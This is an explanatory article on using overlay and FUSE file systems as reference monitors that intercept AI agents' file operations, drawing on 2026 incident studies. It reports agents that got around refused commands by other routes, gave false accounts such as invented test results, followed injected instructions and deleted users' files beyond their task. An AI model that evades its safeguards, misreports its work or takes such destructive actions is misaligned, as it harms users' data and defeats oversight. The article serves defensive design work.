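# Overlay File Systems as Reference Monitors for AI Agents' File Access

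## What is a reference monitor, and how could a file system be one?

A reference monitor is the part of a computer system that checks every attempt by a program to use a protected object, such as a file, and lets through only those that a set of rules allows. The concept entered computer security through a 1972 study for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one machine. In 2026 several research groups applied it to AI agents, which are language models that use tools in a loop to complete a user's task on a computer. An agent opens, changes and deletes files with its user's privileges. One way to check these operations is with an overlay file system, a layer of software between the agent and the real files. It receives each operation before it takes effect and can allow it, refuse it, hold it, or redirect it to a copy.

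### How an agent reaches a file

A language model only produces text. A program called the harness turns that text into action. The harness sends the model the user's request and a description of the available tools, and the model returns a tool call, which is a structured request to run one of them. The harness runs the tool and sends back the result, and the model then either makes another call or finishes. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as a loop of this kind. A single user request can lead to many tool calls, possibly hundreds, according to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*.

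Agents access files through two kinds of tools. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) compared six major harnesses in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* and found built-in tools for common tasks such as reading, editing and searching files, plus a shell tool that runs any command the model writes. The harness carries out the built-in operations itself. For a shell command, it only starts another program, such as a compiler or a script the model just wrote, and that program opens files without going through the harness.

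Both routes lead to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which has full control of the hardware. Other programs, including the harness and anything the agent starts, run in user space, where the processor blocks direct access to the disk. To use a file, a program in user space has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel to do something such as open a path or delete a name. The kernel passes the request to a file system, the component that translates names and folders into stored data.

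The kernel does check permissions at this point, but it checks those of the user account running the program. If Alice starts an agent, the agent runs as Alice, and the kernel will open her private keys for it as readily as her source code. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) figuratively compares this to running at ring 0, the processor's most privileged level, though the agent is still an ordinary program in user space. The paper objects that the agent has no lower privilege level for actions that originate in, for example, a web page it has just read.

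Two existing parts of Linux make it possible to insert a check here. One is FUSE (Filesystem in Userspace), an interface through which the kernel forwards file operations to an ordinary program, which answers them. By default the kernel does not check file permissions on such a file system, and the Linux kernel documentation's *FUSE* page says the file system is free to apply its own access policy.

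An overlay shows two directory trees as one, keeping the lower tree unchanged and storing changes in the upper tree. When a program opens a lower file for writing, the overlay first copies the file into the upper tree, as Brown explains in *Overlay Filesystem*. When a program deletes a lower file, the overlay records the deletion in the upper tree and leaves the original in place.

### Anderson's three requirements

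In 1972, the Air Force protected its computers mostly by keeping outsiders away from them, and everyone with access held the same clearance. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) considered a different threat, a malicious user who has legitimate access and can run any program. Keeping outsiders away doesn't stop such a user, so the defence has to limit each running program to what an outside authority has allowed its user to access.

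Anderson described the situation with a table, the access matrix, which the study credits to Graham and Denning. Each row is a subject (a user or a program), each column is an object (a file, a device, another program), and each cell lists what that subject may do to that object, such as read it or write to it. The reference monitor is the idea that the system validates every reference against this table. Anderson had a separate name, the reference validation mechanism, for the hardware and software that do the validating, but the recent work on agents mostly uses "reference monitor" for both. The mechanism has to meet three requirements:

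- It must be tamper-proof. If the list of forbidden files sits in a settings file that the agent can edit, the agent can lift the ban.
- It must always be invoked. A check on the harness's file editor that does not extend to the shell leaves a second way to the same file.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. A reviewer can work through a few thousand lines of code, but with several hundred thousand nobody can rule out a case in which the check gives the wrong answer.

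Anderson argues that the second requirement is needed because any programs exempted from the check become part of the security apparatus, so they must also be tamper-proof and small. Without the third, nobody could find out whether the mechanism works in every case, so nobody would have grounds for certifying the system.

The study's example of a system that failed the requirements was a commercial one of the time, the HIS 635 computer running the GCOS III operating system. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write data, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with that confinement switched off, so the check was not always invoked. Even if the operating system itself counted as the validation mechanism, it was far too large to analyse, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, and testers had already broken into it several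 times. The requirements conflict here because extending the mechanism to cover every path makes it bigger and harder to verify.

Like Anderson's malicious user, an agent is already inside the system and can write and run programs. But Anderson's table gives rights to users, and an agent works for a user who is entitled to all of the files in question. The agent therefore needs its own row in the table, with fewer rights than that user, and the system needs a reliable way to tell the agent's processes from the user's. Anderson's concept assumes correct identification and does not specify how to achieve it.

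The easiest way to restrict an agent is to put a rule in its instructions, such as "do not read my SSH keys" (the files that log a user in to other machines). Li and colleagues conclude that such rules satisfy none of Anderson's criteria. That seems right, because other text can override the rule, the model may fail to act on it, and no one can test a language model exhaustively. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 cases of agents misusing files, and in 56 of them the model had not followed an instruction from its user. Researchers in this area therefore commonly conclude that the monitor has to sit outside the model.

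### Complete mediation and safe defaults

The second requirement is better known as complete mediation. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) traces it to Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, whose 1975 principle is that every access to a protected object must pass through the authorization that governs it. This includes accesses during start-up, recovery and maintenance. The principle also casts doubt on the popular shortcut of reusing an earlier approval instead of checking again, because the user may have withdrawn permission in between.

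The same work also recommends fail-safe defaults, meaning that the rules should list what is permitted and the system should refuse everything else. This makes mistakes easier to notice. If someone forgets an entry in a list of permissions, a legitimate request fails and somebody complains, whereas a missing entry in a list of prohibitions allows an access that should have been refused, and quite possibly nobody notices. The safe default is hard to apply to agents because few people could say in advance which files a task will need.

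*Proof-Carrying Contracts* adds that mediation is complete only if the agent can act only through the monitor, which requires isolation. Even a file system that checks every request it receives has no control over requests that go elsewhere.

### The file system in the monitor's place

A file system is suited to the job because the agent's many ways of working all rely on the same few file operations. A built-in editor, a shell command and a compiled program all have to open, read, write, rename or delete files by name. Anderson's table applies with little change: the agent's processes are the subjects, the files are the objects, and the cells hold the operations.

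Several systems from 2026 work this way. In *Airlock* (2026), the agent runs in a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), and a FUSE server with a built-in policy engine checks each file request. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) also puts the agent in a small virtual machine. It makes the user's working directory the read-only lower layer of an overlay and collects the agent's changes in the upper layer. A FUSE program running on the host, outside the virtual machine, presents the combined view to the agent. Keeping changes in the upper layer until someone commits or discards them is called staging. YoloFS, built by Zhong and colleagues, also stages changes, but its file system runs inside the kernel, so running in user space is a design choice rather than part of the definition.

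This arrangement doesn't automatically meet any of Anderson's requirements. Whether the monitor is always invoked depends on how the agent is isolated. Whether it is tamper-proof depends on where the FUSE program runs. According to the Linux kernel documentation, a file system mounted by an ordinary user runs with that user's privileges, which the agent may share.

The size requirement seems the hardest to meet. The checking program can be short, but Anderson's reasoning also applies to everything the check relies on. Hempel and colleagues treat the isolation layer, the monitor and the whole host as trusted and assume they work correctly. A modern host operating system is far larger than the one Anderson rejected for its size.

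### Mechanism and policy

A monitor that met all three requirements would still protect nothing if its rules allowed every operation, though it would count as a reference monitor. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) states formally that a reference monitor takes its policy as a parameter, and that the concept does not determine what the policy should be. Computer scientists call this the separation of mechanism (the means of stopping an operation) from policy (the rules about which operations to stop).

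Hempel and colleagues build their design on this separation. The mechanism, which they call confinement, guarantees that every effect on the outside world goes through the monitor, that none becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and that an effect the monitor refuses never becomes visible outside. Given their assumptions about the host and the isolation, these guarantees hold even if the agent is entirely hostile. The policy, which they call authorization, has no such guarantees, and they can only measure how well it works in experiments.

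The Air Force had an access policy before it had a mechanism to enforce it. Documents had classifications and people had clearances, so the machine only had to compare them. Users of AI agents usually have no comparable policy. For example, a user may ask an agent to tidy up a project without specifying which files count as clutter.

### Three sources of harm

The agent may simply make a mistake. In 130 of the 290 public reports that Zhong and colleagues gathered from February 2024 to March 2026, the model took an action that did not match what the user wanted. One agent tried to delete a file named `~`, but it deleted the user's home directory because the shell reads an unquoted tilde as that directory.

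The agent may also follow someone else's instructions. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will read, such as a web page or a file in a shared project, and the agent acts on them as if they came from the user. Security researchers call such a program a confused deputy because it stays within the authority it was given but uses it for the wrong party. Prompt injection was a cause in 21 of the reports.

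The agent may also run a hostile program without knowing it, even when the model has made no error and followed no attacker's instructions. Zhong and colleagues give the example of an agent that builds a project with a malicious dependency. The build command is ordinary, and the user may well have asked for it. While it runs, a script in the dependency reads the user's SSH key and changes the user's shell settings.

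These counts are weak evidence of how common each source is. They include only cases that somebody noticed and published, some cases have several causes, and people are more likely to miss a successful theft than an emptied home directory.

In all three cases, a process with the user's privileges asks the file system to open or delete something, so the file system can't tell them apart. The monitor can therefore stop harm without identifying its cause, but it can't base its decisions on the cause. A blundering agent isn't trying to defeat the monitor, so even an incomplete monitor will catch many of its errors, although Zhong and colleagues report agents that were refused by one tool and got the same result through another. An attacker will look for gaps, so Anderson's first two requirements matter most for injected instructions and hostile programs.

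### Writing can be undone, reading cannot

In the 207 reports that described actual harm or a demonstrated attack, Zhong and colleagues attributed 44% to overwriting and other writes, 39% to deletion and 17% to leaked secrets. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the cases were unrecoverable. Much of that loss was avoidable in principle, because writes and deletions do permanent damage only if nobody kept the old state. An overlay keeps the original in the lower layer until someone commits the changes, so the monitor can let a doubtful write go ahead on the staged copy and leave the judgement for later.

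A read cannot be undone the way a write can. Restoring a file achieves nothing once an agent has read the password in it, so Zhong and colleagues conclude that a file system has to block such accesses before they happen. The harm comes only when the secret leaves the machine, but a monitor that controls only files cannot prevent a leak after the read. Hempel and colleagues' monitor also controls the network, so it can let the agent read a sensitive file and then check outgoing requests for its contents. Even then, what the agent reads normally goes to the company that runs the model, which they treat as inside the boundary.

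An overlay file system's value as a safeguard depends on whether it can intercept every file operation the agent causes in time to stop it, and whether it can identify which operations to stop. Engineers can work on the first problem by closing off other routes to the files and testing the result. The second depends on what the user wanted, but a request to open a file contains only a path, an operation and perhaps some data.

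## Why check file operations instead of an agent's commands?

Harnesses already check an agent's requests, but they do so before the requests reach the file system, while they are still tool calls or shell text. A monitor in the file system requires extra machinery, so it is worth building only if the existing checks miss a lot. Most of the evidence that they do comes from the 290 public reports of file misuse that Zhong and colleagues collected.

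### Where the reports come from

Users filed 205 of the reports as GitHub issues. Another 31 come from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blog posts and 11 from the US government's National Vulnerability Database. The reports cover 13 harnesses, most often Anthropic's Claude Code (97 reports) and Codex (61). The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action.

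The researchers sorted the reports into 158 incidents (confirmed harm), 49 exploits (a demonstrated attack) and 83 weaknesses (a flaw with no demonstrated harm). To label impacts and causes, they first worked through 100 reports by hand and defined the categories. An AI agent then labelled all 290. The researchers compared its labels with their own on the first 100, reviewed the rest, and revised the definitions as they went. They don't report how often the agent agreed with them, so it is hard to judge how reliable the labels are in the smaller categories.

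These counts are better evidence of how safeguards fail than of how often they fail. Nobody knows how many agent sessions ended without trouble, so a share of reports is not a rate of harm. The large number for Claude Code may only mean that it has many users and that they have a public place to complain. Some reports describe a nuisance rather than a loss, such as a harness that kept asking for permission after the user had chosen "always allow". The impact figures exclude the 83 weaknesses, but the cause counts include them.

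Users can also blame the wrong program in a public report. In March 2026 a user reported that Claude Code was discarding recent changes to a project every ten minutes. Bob (2026), in *The Invisible Git Bomb in Your AI Coding Agent*, repeated the claim and called the evidence thorough. The evidence included more than 95 log entries at exact ten-minute intervals and a live reproduction. The user then traced the fault to one of their own tools running on the same machine, according to an update quoted on Hacker News. This report is not among the 290, but many of those rest on the same kind of evidence, and it is easier to confirm that files are gone than what removed them.

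### What happened to the files

Writes and deletions far outnumbered leaks in the 207 incidents and exploits. In 42% of cases, the harm extended beyond the agent's project: 15% involved system files, 14% the user's other files, and 13% secrets. Agents often have good reason to leave the project folder, so confining them to it would interfere with legitimate work. For example, programs read settings from the user's home directory, and package managers install software in shared folders.

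The agents gave little warning. In reports that recorded the agent's reaction, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, 21% recognised the harm and apologised, and 11% gave a false account, such as invented test results. Users noticed the harm at once in 83% of cases, later in 10%, and never in 8%. The cases that users never noticed come from security researchers and typically involve passwords or keys that an agent sent out silently.

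Nobody could recover 40% of the losses, and somewhat more than half of those were total. Another 29% took substantial effort to recover, such as restoring from backups, and 31% were easy to reverse, often with the version control program Git. Zhong and colleagues point out that Git is weak protection because it covers only selected files inside the project and keeps its history in an ordinary folder that the agent can also delete.

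### Three safeguards and their failures

The six major harnesses in the study use up to three safeguards. A policy on the built-in tools sets which files those tools may touch. A filter compares the text of each shell command with a list of patterns. A sandbox limits which files a shell command can reach while it runs. The defaults varied a good deal in the first half of 2026:

| Harness | Built-in tools, for files outside the project | Default rules in the command filter | Sandbox for shell commands |
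|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Ask | About 150 | Optional |
| Codex CLI | Ask before reading, refuse writes | 120 | On, with fallback |
| OpenCode | Ask | 10 | None |
| Gemini CLI | Refuse | 75 | Optional |
| Cursor | Allow | None | On, with fallback |
| VS Code Copilot | Refuse | 122 | Optional |

"Fallback" means that when a command fails inside the sandbox, the harness offers to rerun it outside. Failures of these safeguards contributed to 147 of the 290 reports, and some reports involve more than one.

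The policy on built-in tools is precise because the harness can identify the exact file the agent requests. But in 77 reports, the agent could also access files through the shell, where the policy does not apply, so the check did not meet Anderson's requirement that it always be invoked. Removing the shell is impractical because agents need it to run builds and tests, and some recent designs give the agent no other tools.

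Filters are meant to close that gap, and they figure in 52 reports. But the text of a command is a poor guide to what it does. There are many ways to delete a file, and a filter that blocks the usual command leaves the others available. In one report, Codex had a built-in ban on that command, and the agent got the same result with a few lines of Python. A single command can also do many things, depending on its arguments and the environment it runs in. Attackers have used the arguments of permitted commands to write files and run their own code. Adding rules helps only with variants that somebody has thought of, and it makes the filter harder to verify. Codex's 120 rules already take about 4,700 lines of code, and Copilot's 122 take about 5,600.

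Sandboxes appear in 41 reports, for a different reason. The operating system enforces a sandbox on file accesses, so it makes no difference how the agent words a command. Some of the sandboxes in the reports blocked test suites, builds or use of the graphics processor. The harness then offered to run the command without the sandbox, and after enough of these offers, users turned the sandbox off. Even inside the sandboxes, an agent could still delete any file it was allowed to write and leak any password it was allowed to read.

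The 77 reports and the 52 reports are good reasons to move the check down to the file operation. But the 41 reports suggest that this will not be enough if the check can only apply a boundary fixed in advance, and another 130 reports involve policies too rigid for the task. That is presumably why Zhong and colleagues designed YoloFS to ask the user about unforeseen accesses as well as to stage changes.

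### Asking the user

When a rule doesn't settle the matter, most harnesses ask the user. This approval step contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the harness was approving actions automatically, in many cases because the user had switched on a mode that runs everything without asking. Without automatic approval, a session can produce hundreds of prompts, and people who face a constant stream of requests stop reading them, which security researchers call approval fatigue. One user repeatedly approved the deletion of configuration files without looking at the prompts.

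The other problem, in 31 reports, is that reading the prompt would not have helped much. Zhong and colleagues asked Codex to replace one word in one file. The approval prompt displayed a multi-line script that checked whether the file existed, replaced the word and then searched for the result. The prompt also included an option to stop asking about that kind of command, which would have approved similar edits to any other file. A short command can be just as hard to judge, because approving a setup script means approving whatever the script contains. In one case, the prompt displayed only the first of several chained commands.

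Carelessness therefore does not explain all 80 cases of automatic approval. Some of these users would probably have approved the harmful command even if they had read it carefully, because its text did not show that it was harmful.

### Two deletions in 2026

Two cases from after the study period illustrate the problem, though both rest on the word of the developer who lost the files. *Bad news* (Guillemot, 2026), an online thread from August, describes how Guillemot asked Anthropic's model Claude Fable to stop agents from filling up the computer's temporary folder. Fable started a review of its own design that Guillemot had not requested. During the review, a safety classifier switched the session to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. That model found that a link inside the temporary folder could cause a deletion to reach files elsewhere, so it wrote a script meant to refuse any deletion outside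 the folder. When the model tested the script on Guillemot's home directory, the script deleted the directory.

Accounts of the last step differ. According to 凤凰网's *Claude安全机制大翻车，AI怒删开发者700GB主目录* (2026), a Chinese report, the script correctly rejected the home directory, but a clean-up step then reused the variable that still held the directory's path and deleted everything there. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* also attributes the deletion to a variable, and puts the loss at 700 GB and a week's work. The permanent loss seems to have been smaller, because Guillemot says that many of the files were on GitHub and that Codex pieced others together from the disk.

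The September case happened on Windows. Antipov (2026) reports in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* that a developer asked Claude Code to refresh a mirror copy of a project. The existing script could not do this in place, so the agent wrote another to delete the old copy first. The copy contained 614 junctions, which are links that look like folders but point elsewhere on the disk. The script followed them into the live project and emptied it.

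The script's log listed 55,550 deletions. According to the developer, 7,332 of those files belonged to the old copy and 48,218 to the live project, and the deletions took 103 seconds. They also damaged the project's Git history, and the developer had no other current copy. Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* says the original Reddit post has disappeared. The mistake itself is plausible, since the 290 reports include an earlier one in which Claude Code followed junctions and deleted a user's Windows profile folders.

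In both cases the agent ran a script whose stated purpose was reasonable. The harm came from the value of a variable or from where some links pointed, and a prompt for the user to approve running the script would have shown neither.

### What a tool-call checker can see

Some newer tools, such as Prempti, check every tool call in one place, including calls to the shell. Prempti is an experimental project from the developers of Falco, a security monitor for servers. According to CNCF, the foundation that hosts Falco, Prempti passes the tool's name, the text of the command, the file path and the working folder to Falco's rule engine before each tool call runs. The engine returns "allow", "deny" or "ask". The default rules return "ask" for files outside the project and "deny" for SSH keys and cloud passwords. If Prempti denies a call, the agent receives a message explaining why.

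This removes the mismatch between built-in tools and the shell when the agent makes a call, but Prempti doesn't monitor what happens after that. CNCF acknowledges that if an agent compiles a program and runs it, Prempti receives the compile and run commands but no information about what the program does to the operating system. The foundation recommends using Prempti alongside a sandbox.

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) examines the content of the call more closely. It intercepts the model's response before the harness acts on it and extracts up to 10,000 pieces of text from the tool call, down to 32 levels of nesting. It flags any call that exceeds these limits as suspicious. It then compares the text with 22 patterns for known kinds of attack, such as commands hidden in database queries or paths to sensitive files, and applies the operator's own policies. It holds high-risk calls for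 up to five minutes while a person decides whether to allow them.

In tests by Yuan and colleagues, Aegis blocked all 48 attacks and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, all of them database queries with an "or" condition. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, which is small compared with the seconds a model takes to respond. The attacks came from documented techniques, in much the same categories as Aegis's patterns, so the results mainly show that the patterns work on the attacks they were written for. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that Aegis may miss new variants and cannot control calls made outside the software it instruments.

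Either tool could examine a script that the agent writes with a file-editing tool, because the tool call contains the script's full text. But the text alone might not have been enough in September. An instruction to empty a folder of copies is harmless if the folder holds only copies, so the checker would have had to find out where 614 links led at the moment the script ran. For a compiled program or a downloaded dependency, the tool call may not contain the text.

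### What changes at the file level

By the time a request reaches the file system, these questions have answers. The shell has expanded its abbreviations, the variable has a value, and the operating system has followed the link. The file system receives an operation on a particular file. Zhong and colleagues argue that a rule should apply to a path so that it covers every command that touches that path. If all accesses pass through the file system, an agent can't use the shell to get around the rule, and nobody has to list every way to delete a file. Approvals also become more useful, since "don't ask again" refers to a file or folder instead of a type of command.

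In Guillemot's case, a rule that limited changes to the project and the temporary folder would have blocked the first deletion elsewhere in the home directory. In the September case, the agent was presumably allowed to change the live project, so a simple path rule would have let the deletions through. Staging the deletions for review would have helped more, but FUSE is a Linux interface, and this happened on Windows.

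Checking at the file level also loses information. A tool-call checker receives the whole command, and it can catch harmful calls that touch no local files, such as a request to erase a remote database. A file system receives a series of small operations without the command that explains them. In the September case, it would have received 55,550 separate deletions, 7,332 of which the developer had asked for. A rule confining the job to the mirror's folder would have separated the requested deletions from the rest, but someone would have had to write it before the job began.

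## How does a user-space overlay intercept and refuse a file operation?

If the September script had run on a FUSE file system, it would have had to wait for a response to each deletion. While a program waits, a monitor in user space can check the operation and refuse it.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a FUSE file system covers Alice's project folder, and her agent runs a script that opens `config.json` there for writing. The script makes a system call containing the path and a set of flags, including one for write access. Because the folder is on a FUSE file system, the kernel must wait for the FUSE program's reply before continuing. The Linux manual page *fuse(4)* describes this exchange as a simple client-server protocol. The kernel, as the client, sends requests through a special device file, and the FUSE program reads them there and writes back replies.

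Opening the file usually takes two requests. The first is a lookup, which contains the name `config.json` and a number that identifies the folder. The FUSE program replies with the file's attributes, such as its size, and a number that identifies the file, called its node ID. The second is the open request, which contains the node ID and the flags. For a file several folders down, the kernel first looks up each folder in turn, unless it still has the replies cached.

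The Linux kernel documentation's *FUSE Overview* traces a single request, using a deletion as its example:

1. The FUSE program sleeps until a request arrives.
2. Another program makes a system call. The kernel puts a request in a queue, wakes the FUSE program and puts the caller to sleep.
3. The FUSE program reads the request and acts on it.
4. The FUSE program writes a reply. The kernel matches the reply to the request, wakes the caller and returns the result.

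A monitor checks the operation against its policy in step 3. If the policy allows the operation, the FUSE program carries it out on the real file and reports success. If not, the FUSE program replies with an error and leaves the real file alone. The kernel does not verify that the FUSE program did what the caller requested, so the FUSE program can also open a different file or return different data.

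The calling process can stay blocked for as long as the check takes, which leaves time to ask a person. The experimental tool airgap does this for package managers such as npm, which run other people's code when they install something. According to the design document in docs.rs' *airgap 0.1.4*, a terminal prompt shows the file and the operation, and the system call waits until the user answers. If there is no terminal, airgap refuses the access.

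File access also fails if the FUSE program crashes. Killing the program breaks its connection to the kernel, and the Linux kernel documentation says the kernel then returns an error for both waiting and new requests.

### What the monitor has to go on

Every request begins with the kind of operation, the node ID, and the user, group and process IDs of the caller. An open request adds flags, a read request adds a position in the file and a number of bytes, and a write request adds those two fields and the data. An open request does not contain a path, so a monitor with rules about paths has to keep its own table of which node ID belongs to which path. The source code in docs.rs' *airgap 0.1.1* fills such a table as lookups arrive and updates it when a program renames or deletes something. An error in the table would make the monitor apply a rule to the wrong file, so a reviewer also has to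 verify this bookkeeping under Anderson's third requirement.

The user ID doesn't distinguish the agent from Alice, because the agent runs as Alice. The process ID is more useful, since the monitor can use it to look up the process's name and the processes that started it. But airgap and several similar tools instead give the agent a private mount namespace, which is a separate list of which file systems appear at which paths. The agent and everything it starts find the overlay at the project's path, while Alice's editor finds the ordinary folder there. Every request that reaches the overlay therefore comes from the agent or a process it started, so the monitor doesn't have to identify the process behind each one.

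The overlay can check any of these requests. A check at lookup can make a file seem not to exist, while a check at open can use the flags to treat reading and writing differently. The gate in airgap checks files when a program opens or creates them. It does not check lookups or folder listings, because these reveal names but not contents. Checking lookups would also mean a prompt for each parent folder on the way to a file. Deleting and renaming are separate requests, which the gate in version 0.1.1 does not check. That fits its purpose of stopping malicious packages from stealing secrets, but a monitor meant to prevent destruction would need to check those requests too.

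### What the program receives

The overlay refuses an operation by putting an error number in its reply, which the kernel returns as the result of the system call. The usual error is EACCES, which most programs display as "Permission denied". Version 0.1.1 of airgap uses several others. A program that tries to write to a protected private key gets the error for a read-only file system, and a program that reads a file that airgap failed to process gets a general input/output error.

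The reply can't include a reason, because according to *fuse(4)* no data should follow an error. Prempti, which checks tool calls, can send the agent a message explaining what it did wrong. When the file system refuses an operation in an agent's script, the agent gets "Permission denied" in the script's output and has to guess whether the cause is a rule or a fault that it should repair. A wrong guess seems quite likely, given the reports of agents that were refused and then got the same result another way. A monitor could send the reason separately, such as through the harness.

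### Which reads and writes reach the monitor

The FUSE program receives the request to open a file before the caller gets any of its contents. Individual reads and writes are a different matter, because the kernel often handles them alone to save time. The Linux kernel documentation's *Fuse I/O Modes* and *FUSE Passthrough* describe four arrangements:

| Mode | Reads that reach the FUSE program | Writes that reach it |
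|---|---|---|
| Direct | All | All, immediately |
| Cached, write-through (the default) | Only those the kernel can't answer from its cache | All, immediately |
| Cached, writeback | Only those the kernel can't answer from its cache | Later, for example when the caller closes the file |
| Passthrough | None | None |

In the cached modes, the kernel keeps file contents in memory and serves repeated reads from there. It may also read ahead, fetching parts of a file that no program has requested yet. A monitor's record of read requests can therefore miss some of a program's reads and include data that no program read. In writeback mode, a program's write can succeed before the data reach the FUSE program, so the FUSE program receives them too late to refuse the write.

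With passthrough, the FUSE program replies to an open request by naming a real file, and the kernel then performs all reads and writes directly on that file. If Alice later withdraws her permission, a program that already has the file open can keep using it. Saltzer and Schroeder warned about this kind of reuse of an old approval. Passthrough also requires administrator-level privileges, partly because a FUSE program could otherwise make the kernel hold open an unlimited number of files that don't count against the program's quota.

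The FUSE program can choose direct or passthrough mode separately for each file it opens. A policy about whole files, such as "the agent may not open this key", works in any of the four modes because the program always receives the open request. It also receives deletion and rename requests, since passthrough applies only to file contents. A monitor that changes what a program reads, or inspects what it writes, cannot use passthrough for those files.

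### How an overlay combines its two layers

An overlay looks for a file in the upper layer first and then in the base. It copies a file to the upper layer before changing it (copy-up) and records a deletion there as a marker with the deleted file's name (a whiteout).

Suppose Alice's project contains `plan.md`, `config.json` and `old.log`. The agent reads the first file, changes the second and deletes the third:

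| After this step | Base | Upper layer | What the agent finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | `plan.md`, `config.json`, `old.log` | Empty | `plan.md`, `config.json`, `old.log` |
| Read `plan.md` | Unchanged | Empty | `plan.md`, `config.json`, `old.log` |
| Change `config.json` | Unchanged | New `config.json` | `plan.md`, new `config.json`, `old.log` |
| Delete `old.log` | Unchanged | New `config.json`, marker for `old.log` | `plan.md`, new `config.json` |

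The last step needs a marker because the upper layer has no copy of `old.log` to remove. Without the marker, the next lookup would find nothing in the upper layer and then find the file in the base. To list a folder, the overlay merges the names from both layers and leaves out those with markers.

Alice can discard the agent's work by deleting the upper layer. If she commits it instead, a program copies the new `config.json` into the base and deletes the real `old.log`. Her changes can conflict with the agent's if she edits `config.json` in the base after the copy-up. The agent keeps getting its own copy because the upper layer takes precedence, and a simple commit would overwrite her edit.

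The Linux kernel's overlay copies a file to the upper layer as soon as a program opens it for writing, so the copy may be unnecessary, as Brown notes. Because a file can be in the upper layer without its contents having changed, a useful review has to compare the two versions.

An overlay also doesn't behave exactly like an ordinary folder. By default, the kernel's overlay refuses to rename a folder that came from the base and returns the same error it would give for a move between two disks. Most programs can handle that error, usually by copying the whole folder instead. The agent's single rename would then appear to a file-level monitor as a long series of copies and deletions.

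### Four responses to an unwanted operation

Refusal is only one of the responses open to a file system. Developers often keep a project's passwords in a file named `.env`. If an agent tries to use that file, the file system can do any of the following:

- **Refuse.** The operation fails with an error, but the agent can still tell that the file exists.
- **Hide.** The file is missing from listings, and an attempt to open it fails as if it did not exist.
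- **Alter the content.** The agent can read the file but gets something other than the real text, such as placeholders where the passwords were.
- **Redirect the write.** The agent can change the file, but the change goes to a copy. When the agent reads the file, it gets the real passwords.

The first three can protect a secret from an agent that tries to read it, but redirection protects only the original file. The four are easy to confuse because descriptions of very different tools all use words like "isolation" and "sandbox".

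### Hiding and altering: agentignore and airgap

xlansoftware's *agentignore 0.4.3* hides files from the agent if they match patterns the user lists in a file named `.agentignore`. Its main purpose is to keep irrelevant material, such as thousands of downloaded packages, out of the text the model has to process. Operations on all other files pass straight through to the real folder, so agentignore does not limit damage to visible files.

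Hiding files causes trouble when the agent's tools need files that the agent itself does not. A build fails without those downloaded packages, for example. The user can therefore list exempt programs in a second file, and by default anything those programs start is also exempt. agentignore recognises the listed programs by name, command line or location on the disk. The developers say the tool is "not a security boundary", and the exemptions are one good reason to agree, because any exempt program could reveal a hidden file to the agent.

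When airgap runs an agent rather than a package manager, it alters file contents instead of asking about file accesses. An agent that opens `.env` sees the name of each setting, with `<redacted value>` in place of the password. airgap recognises private keys by the first bytes of the file, so it still detects a key that has been renamed. It also reports the length of the altered text as the file's size, because programs may rely on that size when they read the file.

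Writing is harder, because the agent edits a version of the file that lacks the real values. airgap compares the edited text with the altered version and merges the differences into the original. It keeps the real password wherever the agent left the placeholder, and replaces it if the agent entered a new value. If the agent removes a line, airgap deletes that setting from the real file, so an agent can destroy a password it can't read. airgap keeps no earlier copy in an upper layer. If it can't parse either version, it returns an error and leaves the original unchanged.

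Any program the agent starts gets the same placeholders. A test that logs in to a database with the password from `.env` would presumably fail, and the user would have to run it outside airgap. The README on docs.rs describes the tool as experimental. The design document, which AI wrote and maintains according to a note in it, lists known gaps in both isolation and secret detection. Airgap is better evidence that a FUSE program can alter file contents consistently than that airgap itself would withstand an attacker.

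### AgentFS: an upper layer in a database

AgentFS, from the database company Turso, redirects writes. In an example from *AgentFS with copy-on-write overlay filesystem*, a developer starts Claude Code through AgentFS in a copy of a project and asks it to remove `README.md`. The agent runs the usual delete command and reports success. Git shows no changes in the real folder, but in a second terminal inside the same AgentFS session, it lists the file as deleted.

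The overlay covers only the working folder, so AgentFS adds a sandbox that makes most other locations read-only. A few folders that the agent's own software needs, such as its settings folder, stay directly writable, and changes there take effect at once. On a Mac, where FUSE is awkward to install, AgentFS runs a small network file server on the same machine and connects to that, and the layers work the same way.

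AgentFS stores its upper layer in a SQLite database, which keeps all its tables in one ordinary file. According to Turso, one table holds each file's name, size and deletion marker, and another holds the contents in blocks. Unchanged files take up no space in the database, but AgentFS copies a whole file into it on the first write. Turso gives the example of a 10 GB project with 1 MB of changes that needs about 1 MB, which is true if the changed files are small. Changing one line of a 1 GB file would add 1 GB.

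Enberg and Costa, in *The Missing Abstraction for AI Agents*, argue that seeing what an agent did is often more useful than restricting it. Because everything is in one database file, a developer can take a snapshot by copying the file and search it with ordinary queries. The database also has a table of tool calls, to which AgentFS only adds rows. Enberg and Costa write that the database records every file operation, but in the layout they describe, the file tables hold current contents, which later writes replace. An intermediate version can therefore be recovered only if someone made a snapshot at the time. In their example, the tool-call table contains only what the agent's code reports.

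### BranchFS: several upper layers at once

*Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes BranchFS, a FUSE file system for agents that try several solutions in parallel. If an agent has three ideas for fixing a bug, BranchFS gives each attempt a branch, which is its own upper layer over the same project. All three attempts can then edit the same file without affecting each other. Creating a branch takes well under a millisecond.

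Branches can have branches of their own. To find a file, BranchFS looks in the current branch, then in its parent, and so on down to the base. If it finds a deletion marker, it stops and reports that the file doesn't exist.

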